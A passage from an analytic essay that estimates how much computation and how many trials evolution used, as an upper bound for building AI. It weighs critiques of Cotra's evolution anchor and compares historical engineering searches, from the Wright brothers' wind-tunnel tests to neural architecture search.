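Each of these trials was also a very noisy test. Suppose, for simplicity, that a population stays the same size and reproduces asexually. Each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and luck makes the actual number vary by about one either way. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage raises the average from 1 to 1.01. Averaging over many carriers reduces this noise, as it does with repeated training runs, but it takes about 10,000 carriers to make the noise as small as the advantage. By a standard result of population genetics, such a mutation has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading when it first appears in a large population, and is otherwise lost by chance.

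One can also measure this as information. If half of the young die before they breed, selection keeps one half of the population over the other, which provides at most one bit per generation. This limit depends only on the share that survives, so it is the same for a thousand animals as for $10^{21}$. Shulman and Bostrom mention that the physicist David MacKay worked out speed limits of this kind for sexual and asexual species.

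An organism's death does not show which gene was at fault, whereas each step in training a neural network calculates a correction for every parameter, and a large model has billions of them.

Shulman and Bostrom list other inefficiencies in evolution. Selection rarely favored intelligence as such, since larger brains need more energy and take longer to mature. Much of the selection acted on immune systems, which must keep up with evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations arose repeatedly. A programmer running an evolutionary search could avoid most of this, and engineers who breed enzymes in a laboratory already select for the one property they want. Cotra adds that the size of a wild population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, so populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Shulman and Bostrom say they know of no good basis for deciding whether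 all these savings would amount to 5, 10, or 25 orders of magnitude.

### The argument for an upper bound

Stated as premises, the case for treating $10^{41}$ FLOP as an upper limit is roughly this:

1. The computation that mattered took place in animals' nervous systems and came to about $10^{41}$ FLOP.
2. If someone repeated the search with that much compute, it would probably succeed again.
3. People can search at least as efficiently as natural selection.

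If so, $10^{41}$ FLOP would probably be enough. Cotra gives about a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would work with 2020 methods. She considers 75 percent defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent.

Her main evidence supports the claim about efficiency. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, less than evolution used in one second. If artificial training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. I find this persuasive for skills such as playing games and recognizing objects, but less so for the general ability to learn new things, which AlphaStar did not have.

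### The cost of the environment

Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects to counting only the neurons' computation. Neurons respond to an environment, and a computer that repeats evolution has to simulate that environment too. AlphaGo, for instance, could not have trained without a simulated Go board. He doesn't know how detailed a world would have to be before intelligence could evolve in it. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, to a planet with a full atmosphere, for which a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer would not be enough.

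The compute needed to simulate the environment depends on how many animals can share a simulated world. One copy of Minecraft running for $10^{16}$ seconds adds $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is negligible next to the original estimate of $10^{41}$. A separate copy for each of $10^{21}$ worms adds $5 \times 10^{48}$ FLOP, fifty million times that estimate. An intermediate option is to use as much compute on the planet as on the neurons, which would double the total. Each ten-meter square of the Earth's surface would then get $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, comparable to a consumer graphics card. That seems enough for decent physics, though perhaps not for the soil as a worm experiences it.

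In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger meanderingmoose takes the objection much further, arguing that evolution acts on whole organisms, so there is no reason to treat neurons differently from hearts or the weather. The post therefore counts atoms. It multiplies $10^{28}$ atoms in a person by $10^{10}$ people and by $10^6$ for other life and its surroundings, and assumes one calculation per atom per second. The post gives a total of $10^{70}$, but multiplying these factors by the $10^{16}$ seconds gives $10^{60}$.

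The lower number also appears in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of the criticisms, written in a 2023 mentorship program. The review distinguishes what evolution actually took, which includes the atoms, from what people would need to imitate it, which is what the upper bound concerns. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence copies nature closely. But if people can choose a simpler environment, the estimate no longer rests on what happened in evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed environment that would work, and gave up partly for this reason.

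### A bound from sunlight

Ege Erdil has proposed a way to put an upper bound on evolution's compute without deciding what to simulate. Life's computation needs energy, and nearly all of that energy comes from the Sun. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he divided the energy the Earth has received by the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for an elementary step of computing, and got $10^{45}$ FLOP. They consider this too high because no organism computes at the physical limit. Using the efficiency of the human brain instead gives $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, and using that of the whole human body gives $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, which they recommend as the new upper bound.

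These numbers are hard to reproduce from that description. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts, or $1.7 \times 10^{33}$ joules over $10^{16}$ seconds. A brain uses 20 watts for perhaps $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At that rate, the sunlight could power about $10^{47}$ FLOP, roughly a million times the revised figure. The gap would make sense if the calculation counted only energy that passes through animals, since plants capture around a thousandth of sunlight and animals eat a small part of what plants produce. But then the method would again assume that only animals matter, which was the point in dispute.

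I would treat $2 \times 10^{40}$ as a second rough estimate of the same quantity, not as a tighter limit. It is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small difference given her uncertainty about every factor.

### Planets where evolution failed

The history of the nanoGPT speedrun lists only the attempts that set records, and evolution's history similarly leaves out the planets where intelligence never evolved. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their past, even if it happens on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It casts doubt on the assumption that a repeat of the search would succeed. If one planet in a million produced intelligence, then by the formula in the previous section a 95 percent chance of success would take about three million repeats, or $3 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute a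 similar adjustment, of up to six orders of magnitude, to Erdil.

How much to worry depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. It makes easy evolution $10^{1000}$ times more likely than the extreme case above, because there would be that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will distrust such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers. On this view, human existence is no evidence about how hard evolution was, so we have to rely on other evidence.

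Some of that evidence comes from intelligence that evolved separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from humans. We would find intelligence in our own lineage however unlikely it was, but this selection effect does not guarantee it in other lineages, so the path from simple nerves to fairly complex brains was probably not a fluke. This evidence does not cover whatever separates elephants from humans, or any lucky feature that the common ancestor already had.

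The timing of intelligence on Earth is another clue to how unlikely its evolution was. Robin Hanson gives the example of a thief who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, three of which would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among thieves who succeed, each of these three locks takes about the same time, some 15 or 20 minutes, and about as much time is left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left. If intelligence had needed seven very unlikely steps, only 21 percent of the planets where it evolved would have reached it this early.

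So there were probably few very unlikely steps, and with high confidence no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model can't be used to estimate how unlikely each step was, because when evolution succeeds in the time available, an extremely unlikely step takes about as long as a merely very unlikely one. A single lucky step could therefore still greatly increase the compute needed to repeat evolution. Such a step matters less if it came before neurons, because programmers can start the simulation with neurons already in it.

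### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will build general AI by this kind of search. He distinguishes an inner algorithm that does the thinking, as a brain does, from an outer algorithm that designs the inner one, as natural selection designed the brain. He expects people to write the brain's learning algorithm themselves, through theory and testing. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the program code, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and engineers take evolution's place. He points out that when people wanted machines that flap their wings, they studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of random body plans.

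He expects the pattern to hold because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in pictures. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

Critics reply that automated search does find learning algorithms. Meta-learning researchers train systems that learn how to learn, and a language model such as GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, although nobody programmed that ability into it. Byrnes answers that meta-learning mostly adjusts a few settings inside an algorithm people designed, and that GPT-3's kind of learning is probably not enough for general intelligence. His post contrasts GPT-3 with a person who keeps revising what they know while thinking about a problem.

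Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments partly support each side, because the agents improved part of a learning algorithm, but only by building on people's existing ideas.

If Byrnes is right, $10^{41}$ FLOP could still be an upper limit, since a better method only lowers the requirement, but it would be a poor estimate of the compute likely to be needed. Training would take closer to the $10^{24}$ FLOP of a human lifetime, which is Cotra's lowest anchor before she adjusts it upward. The engineers' own experiments would require additional compute.

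### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects any attempt to forecast AI from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, illustrates his kind of worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist sees that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts space travel for the year when ships become as large as the Moon.

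Yudkowsky argues that different methods use compute in different ways, so the amount one method used is a poor guide to how much another would need. He thinks that unless general AI arrives very soon, researchers will reach it by a method whose compute needs nobody can estimate yet. He recalls dismissing an evolution-based estimate years ago as absurdly large. In his view, such estimates appealed to people because they let them ignore how to design a mind. He also doubts that Cotra's anchors provide even a soft upper limit, since that assumes each method would work at all with enough compute. He finds it suspicious that her median date was about thirty years away, as in so many earlier AI forecasts.

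Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's estimates describe one route that might work and do not depend on deep learning being the final method. By the time anyone can afford that route, he argued, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so its cost gives a soft upper limit on the date. He agreed that the exact design of GPT would probably not be enough, but thought something close to it, with decades of further ideas, had a good chance. He also disputed that past forecasts fit the thirty-year pattern closely, and his own median at the time was about forty years.

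The two disagree less about the evolution anchor than they seem to, because neither expects anyone to spend $10^{41}$ FLOP. They disagree about whether an enormous and probably unnecessary method can still help estimate dates. I think it can, but very little. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent, so her median depends mostly on the other anchors. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) praises her report for anticipating the present AI boom, but the credit belongs mainly to the parts about training neural networks at larger scale.

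### Comparison with present training runs

Laboratories rarely publish the compute of their largest training runs, so any comparison with evolution is rough. A hundred thousand H100s running for a hundred days perform about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and a million of them perform $2.4 \times 10^{27}$. The largest current runs probably lie between these figures. The evolution anchor, $10^{41}$ FLOP, is forty trillion times the larger figure, which equals about four minutes of evolution at Cotra's rate. A million H100s would need some eleven trillion years to reach the anchor. Chips and algorithms are improving, but by meanderingmoose's reading of Cotra's forecasts, this anchor alone would not give a 50 percent chance of transformative AI until around 2090.

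The limit is so high that it excludes very little. Estimates of $10^{28}$ and $10^{38}$ FLOP for human-level AI are both consistent with it. It counts against the view that no feasible amount of search could produce intelligence, though less strongly if evolution on Earth was lucky or if the search requires a detailed environment.

Current language models also show that directing the search can save a lot of compute. They can write code and run optimizer experiments by themselves after training on a tiny fraction of the anchor, equivalent to about four minutes of evolution. Some of this saving comes from learning from text written by people, because the training compute doesn't include the evolution that produced human brains. Nobody knows how much compute a model would need to reach the same abilities without human text.

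Evolution's number of trials transfers to AI research even less well than its compute. If each of its $6 \times 10^{29}$ animal lives took 1.4 GPU-hours, as a run of the speedrun does, the total would be about $8 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP, millions of times more than evolution used. Evolution could run so many trials because a nematode's life took so little compute. A laboratory whose trials each take an hour on a chip has to find its improvements in far fewer.

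## How many trials engineers have needed

Notebooks, company histories and technical papers record how many candidates some engineers tried before they succeeded. The counts range from four full-size aircraft to a quarter of a million electronic circuits. One project tested strips of steel in a wind tunnel, while another tested machines that could kill their pilots, so the expense and danger of each trial matter as much as the count.

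### The Wright brothers' wings

George Cayley described a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and in 1909 several practical airplanes flew at an air show in Reims. In between, inventors built and tested at least 100 designs, according to the cognitive scientists Bradshaw and Lienert in *The Invention of the Airplane*. People other than the Wright brothers tested 39 craft up to 1906, and only four of those flew farther than 300 feet. By 1905 the Wrights were flying 24 miles at a time.

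Wilbur and Orville Wright built only four full-size craft up to their first powered flight: gliders in 1900, 1901 and 1902, and the Flyer of 1903. According to NASA, the 1901 glider produced a third of the lift they had calculated from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. They mounted a model wing on a wheel attached to a bicycle and rode through Dayton to make a wind, but the conditions were hard to control. So they built a wind tunnel and tested small steel wings that they cut and hammered in their bicycle shop.

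Accounts differ on how many wings the Wright brothers tested. NASA gives between one and two hundred models in quick tests in October 1901, and about 30 in detailed ones. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, a page from an online museum, gives more than 200 in quick tests and 57 in detailed ones. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models in the formal tests, which ran from late November to mid-December. The data for many models no longer exist, which may explain part of the disagreement. All these figures fit a search of one or two hundred quick trials followed by 30 to 60 careful ones, which is a sensible way to search when quick scores are noisy.

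The Wright brothers' tests showed that long, thin wings work better than short, broad ones, and that a standard constant in the lift calculation was wrong. They used these results in their 1902 glider, the first successful aircraft that a pilot could control in all three axes.

### Testing the parts separately

Bradshaw and Lienert attribute the Wright brothers' speed mainly to their habit of testing the parts of an airplane separately. Early inventors varied at least nine features, including the number of wings, their curvature, their span and the position of the tail. Multiplying the options for each feature gives 12,960,000 designs. An inventor who built whole aircraft could try only a few of them, and a test flight gave little guidance about what to change. If a craft flew 80 feet and came down, the wings might have been too weak, the drag too high, the balance wrong or the pilot clumsy.

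Octave Chanute, an American engineer, tried to speed up this kind of search in 1896. He built a glider with six pairs of wings that he could move around the body, so he could test several designs with one craft. After a series of rearrangements it flew 82 feet, and with an extra surface above the wings it flew 188 feet.

The Wrights started from what an airplane needs, which is enough lift, enough thrust and a way for the pilot to control it. They solved sideways control in 1899 with a five-foot kite whose wings twisted. They worked on lift in the wind tunnel, and on thrust with a theory that treated the propeller as a moving wing.

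Bradshaw and Lienert's list shows how much this saved. A wing is one combination of curvature, span, chord (the distance from front edge to back) and outline, which makes $5 \times 20 \times 5 \times 4 = 2{,}000$ wings. Each occurs in 6,480 complete designs, so every wing that failed in the tunnel ruled out 6,480 aircraft without anyone building them. If all nine features had worked independently and each had given its own signal, 126 tests would have covered every option. But real features interact. For instance, one wing disturbs the air that reaches another, so the brothers also tested models in pairs and threes.

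The Wright brothers reduced their work in two other ways, according to Bradshaw in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*. They knew how much lift they needed (for example, 125 kilos for an 80-kilo pilot in a 45-kilo glider), so they could stop at a wing that was good enough instead of looking for the best one. They also had a formula that predicted the lift of a full-size wing from a model a couple of inches long. Without it, they might have needed a tunnel large enough for real wings, which they probably could not have afforded.

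If the Wrights did test 200 wing models, that was about twice the number of full-size designs that Bradshaw and Lienert count over 110 years. But the Wrights could test 50 models in three weeks without anyone leaving the ground. They also drew heavily on earlier work. Cayley had separated lift from propulsion a century earlier, and Chanute and his colleague Augustus Herring had introduced the sturdy biplane structure that the Wrights copied.

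Bradshaw and Lienert reach their explanation by elimination. Other inventors also worked in teams, were short of money, flew gliders and built light, strong craft, but none kept up with the brothers. The brothers' concern with active control was unusual too, but Bradshaw and Lienert think it explains only part of their success. Other causes are hard to rule out with only one successful team to study. *Flying bicycles* (2005) puts more weight on how the brothers reasoned. They used their understanding of wings to develop a theory of propellers and were good at finding counterexamples to arguments. It argues that the psychological theories and computer programs of its time did not capture this kind of thinking. The two explanations are compatible, since someone has to notice that a problem splits into parts before anyone can test the parts.

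Bradshaw also applied the lesson to AI. Suppose a new learning system beats an old one by 2 percent. It may contain a new component that adds 25 percent and flaws elsewhere that take away 23, but a researcher who sees only the total will not know. Moving the component into the old system might give a much better result than either. The speedrun's optimizer track avoids some of this confusion by fixing the model and the data. But Bradshaw pointed out that AI researchers had no equivalent of the lift formula, so they could not calculate from a test on one problem how a system would do on another.

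### Theory and models in place of trials

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a general account of such savings in 1960. He thought that all growth of knowledge comes from trying variations and keeping what works. The variations are "blind" because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed, though they need not be random. Many trials are vicarious, taking place in a substitute for the real environment. For example, a person who can look for a door does not have to find it by touch. In his view, sight, memory and thought all replace physical trials in this way, and people and animals acquired these shortcuts through earlier rounds of blind variation.

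Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of his field, applied this account to engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He argued that engineering knowledge grows partly because engineers find better substitutes for trials of the real thing, such as calculations and tests on models.

One of his cases is the propeller research that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University in 1916. No theory at the time predicted a propeller's performance well enough for designers to rely on. Durand and Lesley therefore made model propellers that varied systematically in shape, measured their performance, and gave designers the results. They did have laws of similarity, which relate a model's performance to that of a full-size propeller.

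A theory can reduce the cost of a search even if it cannot identify the best candidate. A theory that predicts good candidates raises the share of trials that succeed, which reduces $N$ in the search-cost formula. A theory that relates a small model to the real thing, as the Wrights' lift formula did, lets engineers rely on tests of the model, which reduces $c$.

### Ammonia catalysts

Chemists had much less theory to help them choose catalysts, the substances that speed up a reaction without being used up. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed in the laboratory that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia, the basis of artificial fertilizer, over the metal osmium. The world supply of osmium was only 80 kilograms, as Ertl (2007) notes in *Reactions at Surfaces*, his Nobel lecture. Uranium also worked, but it was expensive and very sensitive to water and oxygen. The chemical company BASF needed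 a cheap catalyst, and its chemist Alwin Mittasch led the search.

Ertl says that Mittasch ran thousands of tests. The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* puts the total at about 20,000. The company ran them over years, keeping 24 small reactors going day and night, which works out to more than 800 tests per reactor. The total includes tests to refine the catalyst, so finding it took fewer. By the usual historical account, an iron ore from Sweden gave a strikingly good result before the end of 1909, the first year of the search.

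Two British chemists had already tried iron filings in 1884, with uncertain results, and Haber had begun a methodical study with iron in 1904, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. The Swedish ore worked better because it was impure. In the catalyst that the search produced, small amounts of aluminum and calcium oxides keep the iron particles from fusing, and potassium speeds up the reaction.

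A made-up example shows why such a mixture could take thousands of tests. Suppose there are 30 possible additives, each at five concentrations. If an additive helps on its own, a chemist can find the best one in 150 tests and the best partner for it in another 145. If additives help only in pairs, the chemist may have to test 25 mixtures for each of 435 pairs, or 10,875 in total. An ore that already contains a good pair can therefore save many tests.

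The search succeeded long before anyone could explain why the catalyst worked. At a symposium in 1974, a pioneer of the field said it was still unsettled whether nitrogen took part in the key step as molecules or as single atoms. Ertl's work later settled the mechanism well enough to calculate the yields of industrial plants, but chemists still don't fully understand the catalyst. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new findings on how the additives keep the iron active and stable.

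### Edison's filaments and Dyson's cyclones

Thomas Edison's light bulb is the most famous example of trial and error, but popular accounts exaggerate the number of trials. The saying that he found thousands of things that would not work comes from a story about his storage battery, told in the 1910 authorized biography by Frank Dyer and Thomas Martin. The usual figure for the bulb, 6,000 plant materials, is Edison's own recollection and mostly covers the search for a better filament after he had a working lamp. His laboratory's first good carbon lamp, in October 1879, used cotton thread and burned for about 13 or 14 hours. Bamboo filaments, which his team found in 1880, could last more than a thousand hours.

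Edison used physics to narrow his search before he carbonized any plants. For a given power, a filament with a higher resistance draws less current, so the supply wires waste less energy. If the filament's resistance is 100 times higher, the wires need only a hundredth of the copper to lose the same fraction of the power. Copper was a large part of the cost of lighting a city, so Edison looked for thin, high-resistance filaments, while most of his rivals used thick, low-resistance ones. He also spent about a year on platinum before he returned to carbon, and no count of plant fibers includes that work.

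James Dyson says that he built 5,127 prototypes of his bagless vacuum cleaner over about five years, roughly three a day. The count is his own, but it is specific and he has repeated it consistently. Sawmills already used large cyclones, cones in which spinning air throws dust against the walls. Dyson needed a small one that caught fine household dust, and he usually changed one thing at a time to see its effect. Most of the prototypes were small variations on a design that already worked to some degree, so 5,127 overstates the number of ideas he needed.

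### Engineers who let chance propose the candidates

Some engineers have used searches closer to natural selection. In directed evolution, which won Frances Arnold a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a chemist makes thousands of variants of an enzyme (a protein that acts as a catalyst), tests them, keeps the best and mutates those again. The mutations are mostly undirected, and the chemist directs the process by choosing what to select for.

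One of the best-documented cases is an enzyme that the companies Merck and Codexis developed to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin and described in 2010. The starting enzyme had no detectable activity on the molecule they needed to convert. They used a computer model of its shape to choose the first changes, then tested about 36,000 variants over 11 rounds, or about 3,300 per round. The final enzyme differed from the original in 27 of its roughly 300 building blocks. There are about $10^{73}$ ways to make 27 changes to a protein of that length, so searching for all 27 at once would have been hopeless. Working in rounds succeeded because the companies could measure partial improvements. It also helped that the starting enzyme already performed the right kind of reaction on other molecules.

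Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, gave his search much less help. In 1996 he used simulated evolution to configure a corner of a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a low tone from a high one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, which allows about $10^{542}$ configurations. He tested 50 candidates per generation for about 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials. At about five seconds each, the testing alone took two weeks.

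The resulting circuit worked with fewer than 40 of its 100 cells and without a clock, which an engineer would normally have used to time the signal. But it depended on physical quirks of that particular chip and became unreliable at temperatures far from the laboratory's. An engineer would have needed far fewer trials to design a circuit that did the same task and worked on any chip of the type. Thompson wanted to find out what evolution would do without an engineer's habits, so he cared less about the number of trials than about how strange the result was.

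A NASA team made more practical use of the method in designing a small antenna that flew on three satellites in 2006. Their program evolved bent-wire shapes and scored them in a simulator, so they could test each shape without building it. The team reported that the antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for a conventional one. When the planned orbit changed, they could rerun the search with new requirements. Antenna physics was understood well enough for the simulator to stand in for physical tests, so the team could rely on random variation to generate shapes.

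| Project | Trials | Time | What the engineers knew at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers, wing models | 100 to 200 quick, 30 to 60 detailed | A few months in 1901 | Lilienthal's tables and a lift formula |
| Wright brothers, full-size craft to first powered flight | 4 | 1900 to 1903 | Chanute's biplane structure, and their own kite and tunnel tests |
| Ammonia catalyst | About 20,000, including refinement | Years, from 1909 | Osmium and uranium worked, and iron worked poorly |
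| Edison, plant filaments | About 6,000, by his recollection | Mostly 1880 | Carbon glowed in a vacuum, and the filament needed high resistance |
| Dyson, cyclones | 5,127, by his account | About 5 years | Large industrial cyclones worked |
| Sitagliptin enzyme | About 36,000 variants | 11 rounds | A related enzyme and a model of its shape |
| Thompson, tone-detecting circuit | About 250,000 | 2 to 3 weeks | How to score a circuit, with no design to start from |

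### What direction saved

The table does not show that directed searches always need fewer trials. Thompson's search was the least directed and used the most trials, but it was also one of the quickest, because a trial took five seconds. The Wrights could run very few trials of full-size aircraft, so they learned as much as possible before each one. Engineers tend to put in more thought when each trial takes more time or money, so it is difficult to separate the effect of direction from the effect of the time and money per trial.

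The history of flight gives a rough estimate of how many trials the Wrights' approach saved. None of the 39 craft that others tested up to 1906 came close to the Wrights' performance. By the formula for undirected search, 39 failures in a row are unlikely if the hit rate is above about 7 percent. At 7 percent, a builder would need about 14 craft on average, three or four times as many as the Wrights. At 0.1 percent, the builder would need 250 times as many as the Wrights. So the data suggest that the Wrights' approach reduced the number of full-size craft needed by at least a factor of three, and they set no upper limit on the saving. Many of the rivals copied birds or each other, so the saving over a truly undirected search would be larger still.

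Comparing engineers with evolution gives much larger ratios, but they are much less meaningful. Animals have lived perhaps $6 \times 10^{29}$ lives, or $3 \times 10^{27}$ for each of the Wrights' 200 wing models. Most of those animals were worms, and natural selection was not directed at flight. A bird also has to grow from an egg, feed itself, heal and reproduce, none of which the Flyer could do. The engineers also began with some of evolution's results. The Wrights could watch birds, and Merck and Codexis started from a natural enzyme.

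A fair comparison would give both searches the same goal, starting point and cost per trial. Computer experiments can come close to this, but historical comparisons do not.

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) listed 32 problems with both evolved and engineered solutions, including flying, pumping blood, detecting light and storing energy. The group, which studies how AI might develop, planned to collect the best performance of both kinds of solution over time for each problem. It would then measure how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's performance to matching it and then doubling it, and whether progress changed speed around the time they matched it. It also planned to examine how efficient the first engineered solutions were, how long engineers took to beat evolution on efficiency, and how closely their designs resembled natural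 ones.

The page describes a project still in progress and gives no results, so we cannot tell from it whether engineers usually catch up quickly. The plan is to measure years and performance, not trials, so even complete results would not show how many candidates the engineers had to build.

### Kokotajlo's argument from flight

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made a related comparison using only flight, in answer to people who argue that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood, and because evolution took so long to produce it. He says the same reasoning would have led someone in the nineteenth century to expect airplanes to be far off. Birds flap, grow feathers, repair themselves and sense tiny eddies in the air, and nobody then understood how they soared without flapping. Engineers reproduced almost none of this, but they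 did need an engine with enough power for its weight.

He and a research assistant collected data on engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. From this he concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane but not the decade of the invention. For AI, he suggests that the key variables may be the size of a neural network and the length of its training. If a network as large as the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, is not enough, a network ten times as large, trained ten times as long, might make the remaining problem easier.

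Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be difficult, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. He thinks an objector has to show both that some particular property of the brain is necessary and that engineers will not work it out soon after they have enough computing power. He calls the case of flight weak evidence and says a study of many such inventions would be worth having. AI Impacts had planned something similar.

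Bradshaw and Lienert's history only partly supports Kokotajlo. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, built a four-ton steam-powered craft that rose two feet and broke its guard rail. It had enough power to leave the ground, but Maxim had no good way to control it. This suggests that control was important, and the Wrights worked out how to control a craft using kites and gliders, without engines. But they made their first powered flight only nine years after Maxim's attempt, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that the details follow fairly soon once the key variable is in place.

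Readers raised two doubts about his choice of example. First, nuclear fusion might support the opposite conclusion, because its key variables, temperature and pressure, have been clear for decades and it still does not supply power. Second, flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be the easier problem.

Kokotajlo pointed out that if one trial means training a brain-sized network for a human lifetime, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer with a thousand times as much compute could try a thousand designs. His critic replied that this would work only if larger models had already removed most of the difficulty, or if there had been little to begin with. If major insights were still missing, a small number of very large trials would not, in the critic's view, supply them. The critic compared this to a company that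 wants to build tiny self-replicating robots, has no good idea how, and gets a thousand attempts with a very precise 3D printer.

Kokotajlo agreed that the success of search depended on how much was missing, but disagreed about how much that was. In an undirected search, a thousand trials give a 95 percent chance of success if about one design in 330 works, but a chance of only about one in a thousand if one design in a million works. The critic also expected short timelines, because he thought the remaining problems were not very large. He objected to the idea that searching through large models would solve them if they were.

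## Machine-learning searches before language models

Kokotajlo and his critic disagreed about whether a search through many large models could supply missing ideas. Machine-learning researchers had by then spent years running automated searches on small models, and their papers often report both the number of trials and the chip time. The searches in this section date from about 2016 to 2023, before language models became the usual way to propose candidates. Several teams worked on the same problem, which makes the resources they used easier to compare than those used by the Wright brothers and BASF.

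### Neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations it applies, in what order, and how its layers connect. In neural architecture search, people first define a search space, the set of architectures a program may consider. The program then proposes candidates from that space, trains each one briefly, and scores it by its accuracy on held-out data.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a neural network, the controller, to propose candidate networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (small windows that slide over an image and respond to patterns), with four options for each. This gives 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has $64^{15} \approx 10^{27}$ variants, not counting the extra connections between layers. Each candidate trained for 50 epochs,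 or passes through the training images, to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The controller then raised the probability of the choices that had led to above-average accuracy.

The best of 12,800 candidate networks misclassified 4.47 percent of the test images. The researchers then widened its layers by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent, about level with the best human designs, one of which reached 3.46 percent.

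The search used 800 GPUs at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, says that it ran for three to four weeks. Four weeks would be 22,400 GPU-days, or 42 GPU-hours per candidate. The GPUs were NVIDIA K40s, which peak at about 1/230 of an H100's speed, so four weeks would equal about 2,300 H100-hours, a sixth of what Prime Intellect's agents later used in two weeks on the speedrun.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, reduced the compute needed by narrowing the search. They fixed the overall layout of the network and had the controller design only two small building blocks, or cells, which the network repeats many times. The controller assembled the cells from 13 operations that the researchers chose because they were common in published networks. The team trained 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs each in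 small networks, then trained the best 250 in full.

The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, which is 2,000 GPU-days, or 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. A footnote in the paper mistakenly gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours. These were faster P100 chips, so the saving in compute was about fivefold. The resulting network, NASNet, also did well outside the proxy. When built larger and trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 82.7 percent accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published human design.

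*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searched the same space by simulated evolution. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one with a single random change, trained the copy for 25 epochs, and removed the oldest network. Removing the oldest instead of the worst protects against lucky scores, because an architecture can last only if its copies also score well when they are trained.

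One such search trained 20,000 networks on 450 K40s in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues ran five searches each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling to compare the three methods. Together these searches trained 300,000 networks and took about 47,000 GPU-days, not counting the runs that tuned evolution and reinforcement learning. Evolution improved fastest at the start, but reinforcement learning caught up, and both beat random sampling. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 percent for a NASNet of about the same size.

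### Sharing weights between candidates

All three searches trained each network for hours, recorded one number and discarded the network. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, kept the trained parameters, or weights, and let other candidates reuse them. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate. If two candidates apply the same filter at the same position, they use the same weights there. The program alternates between training the shared weights for one pass through the data and training the controller. It scores each candidate by its accuracy on a single batch of validation images, without training it separately.

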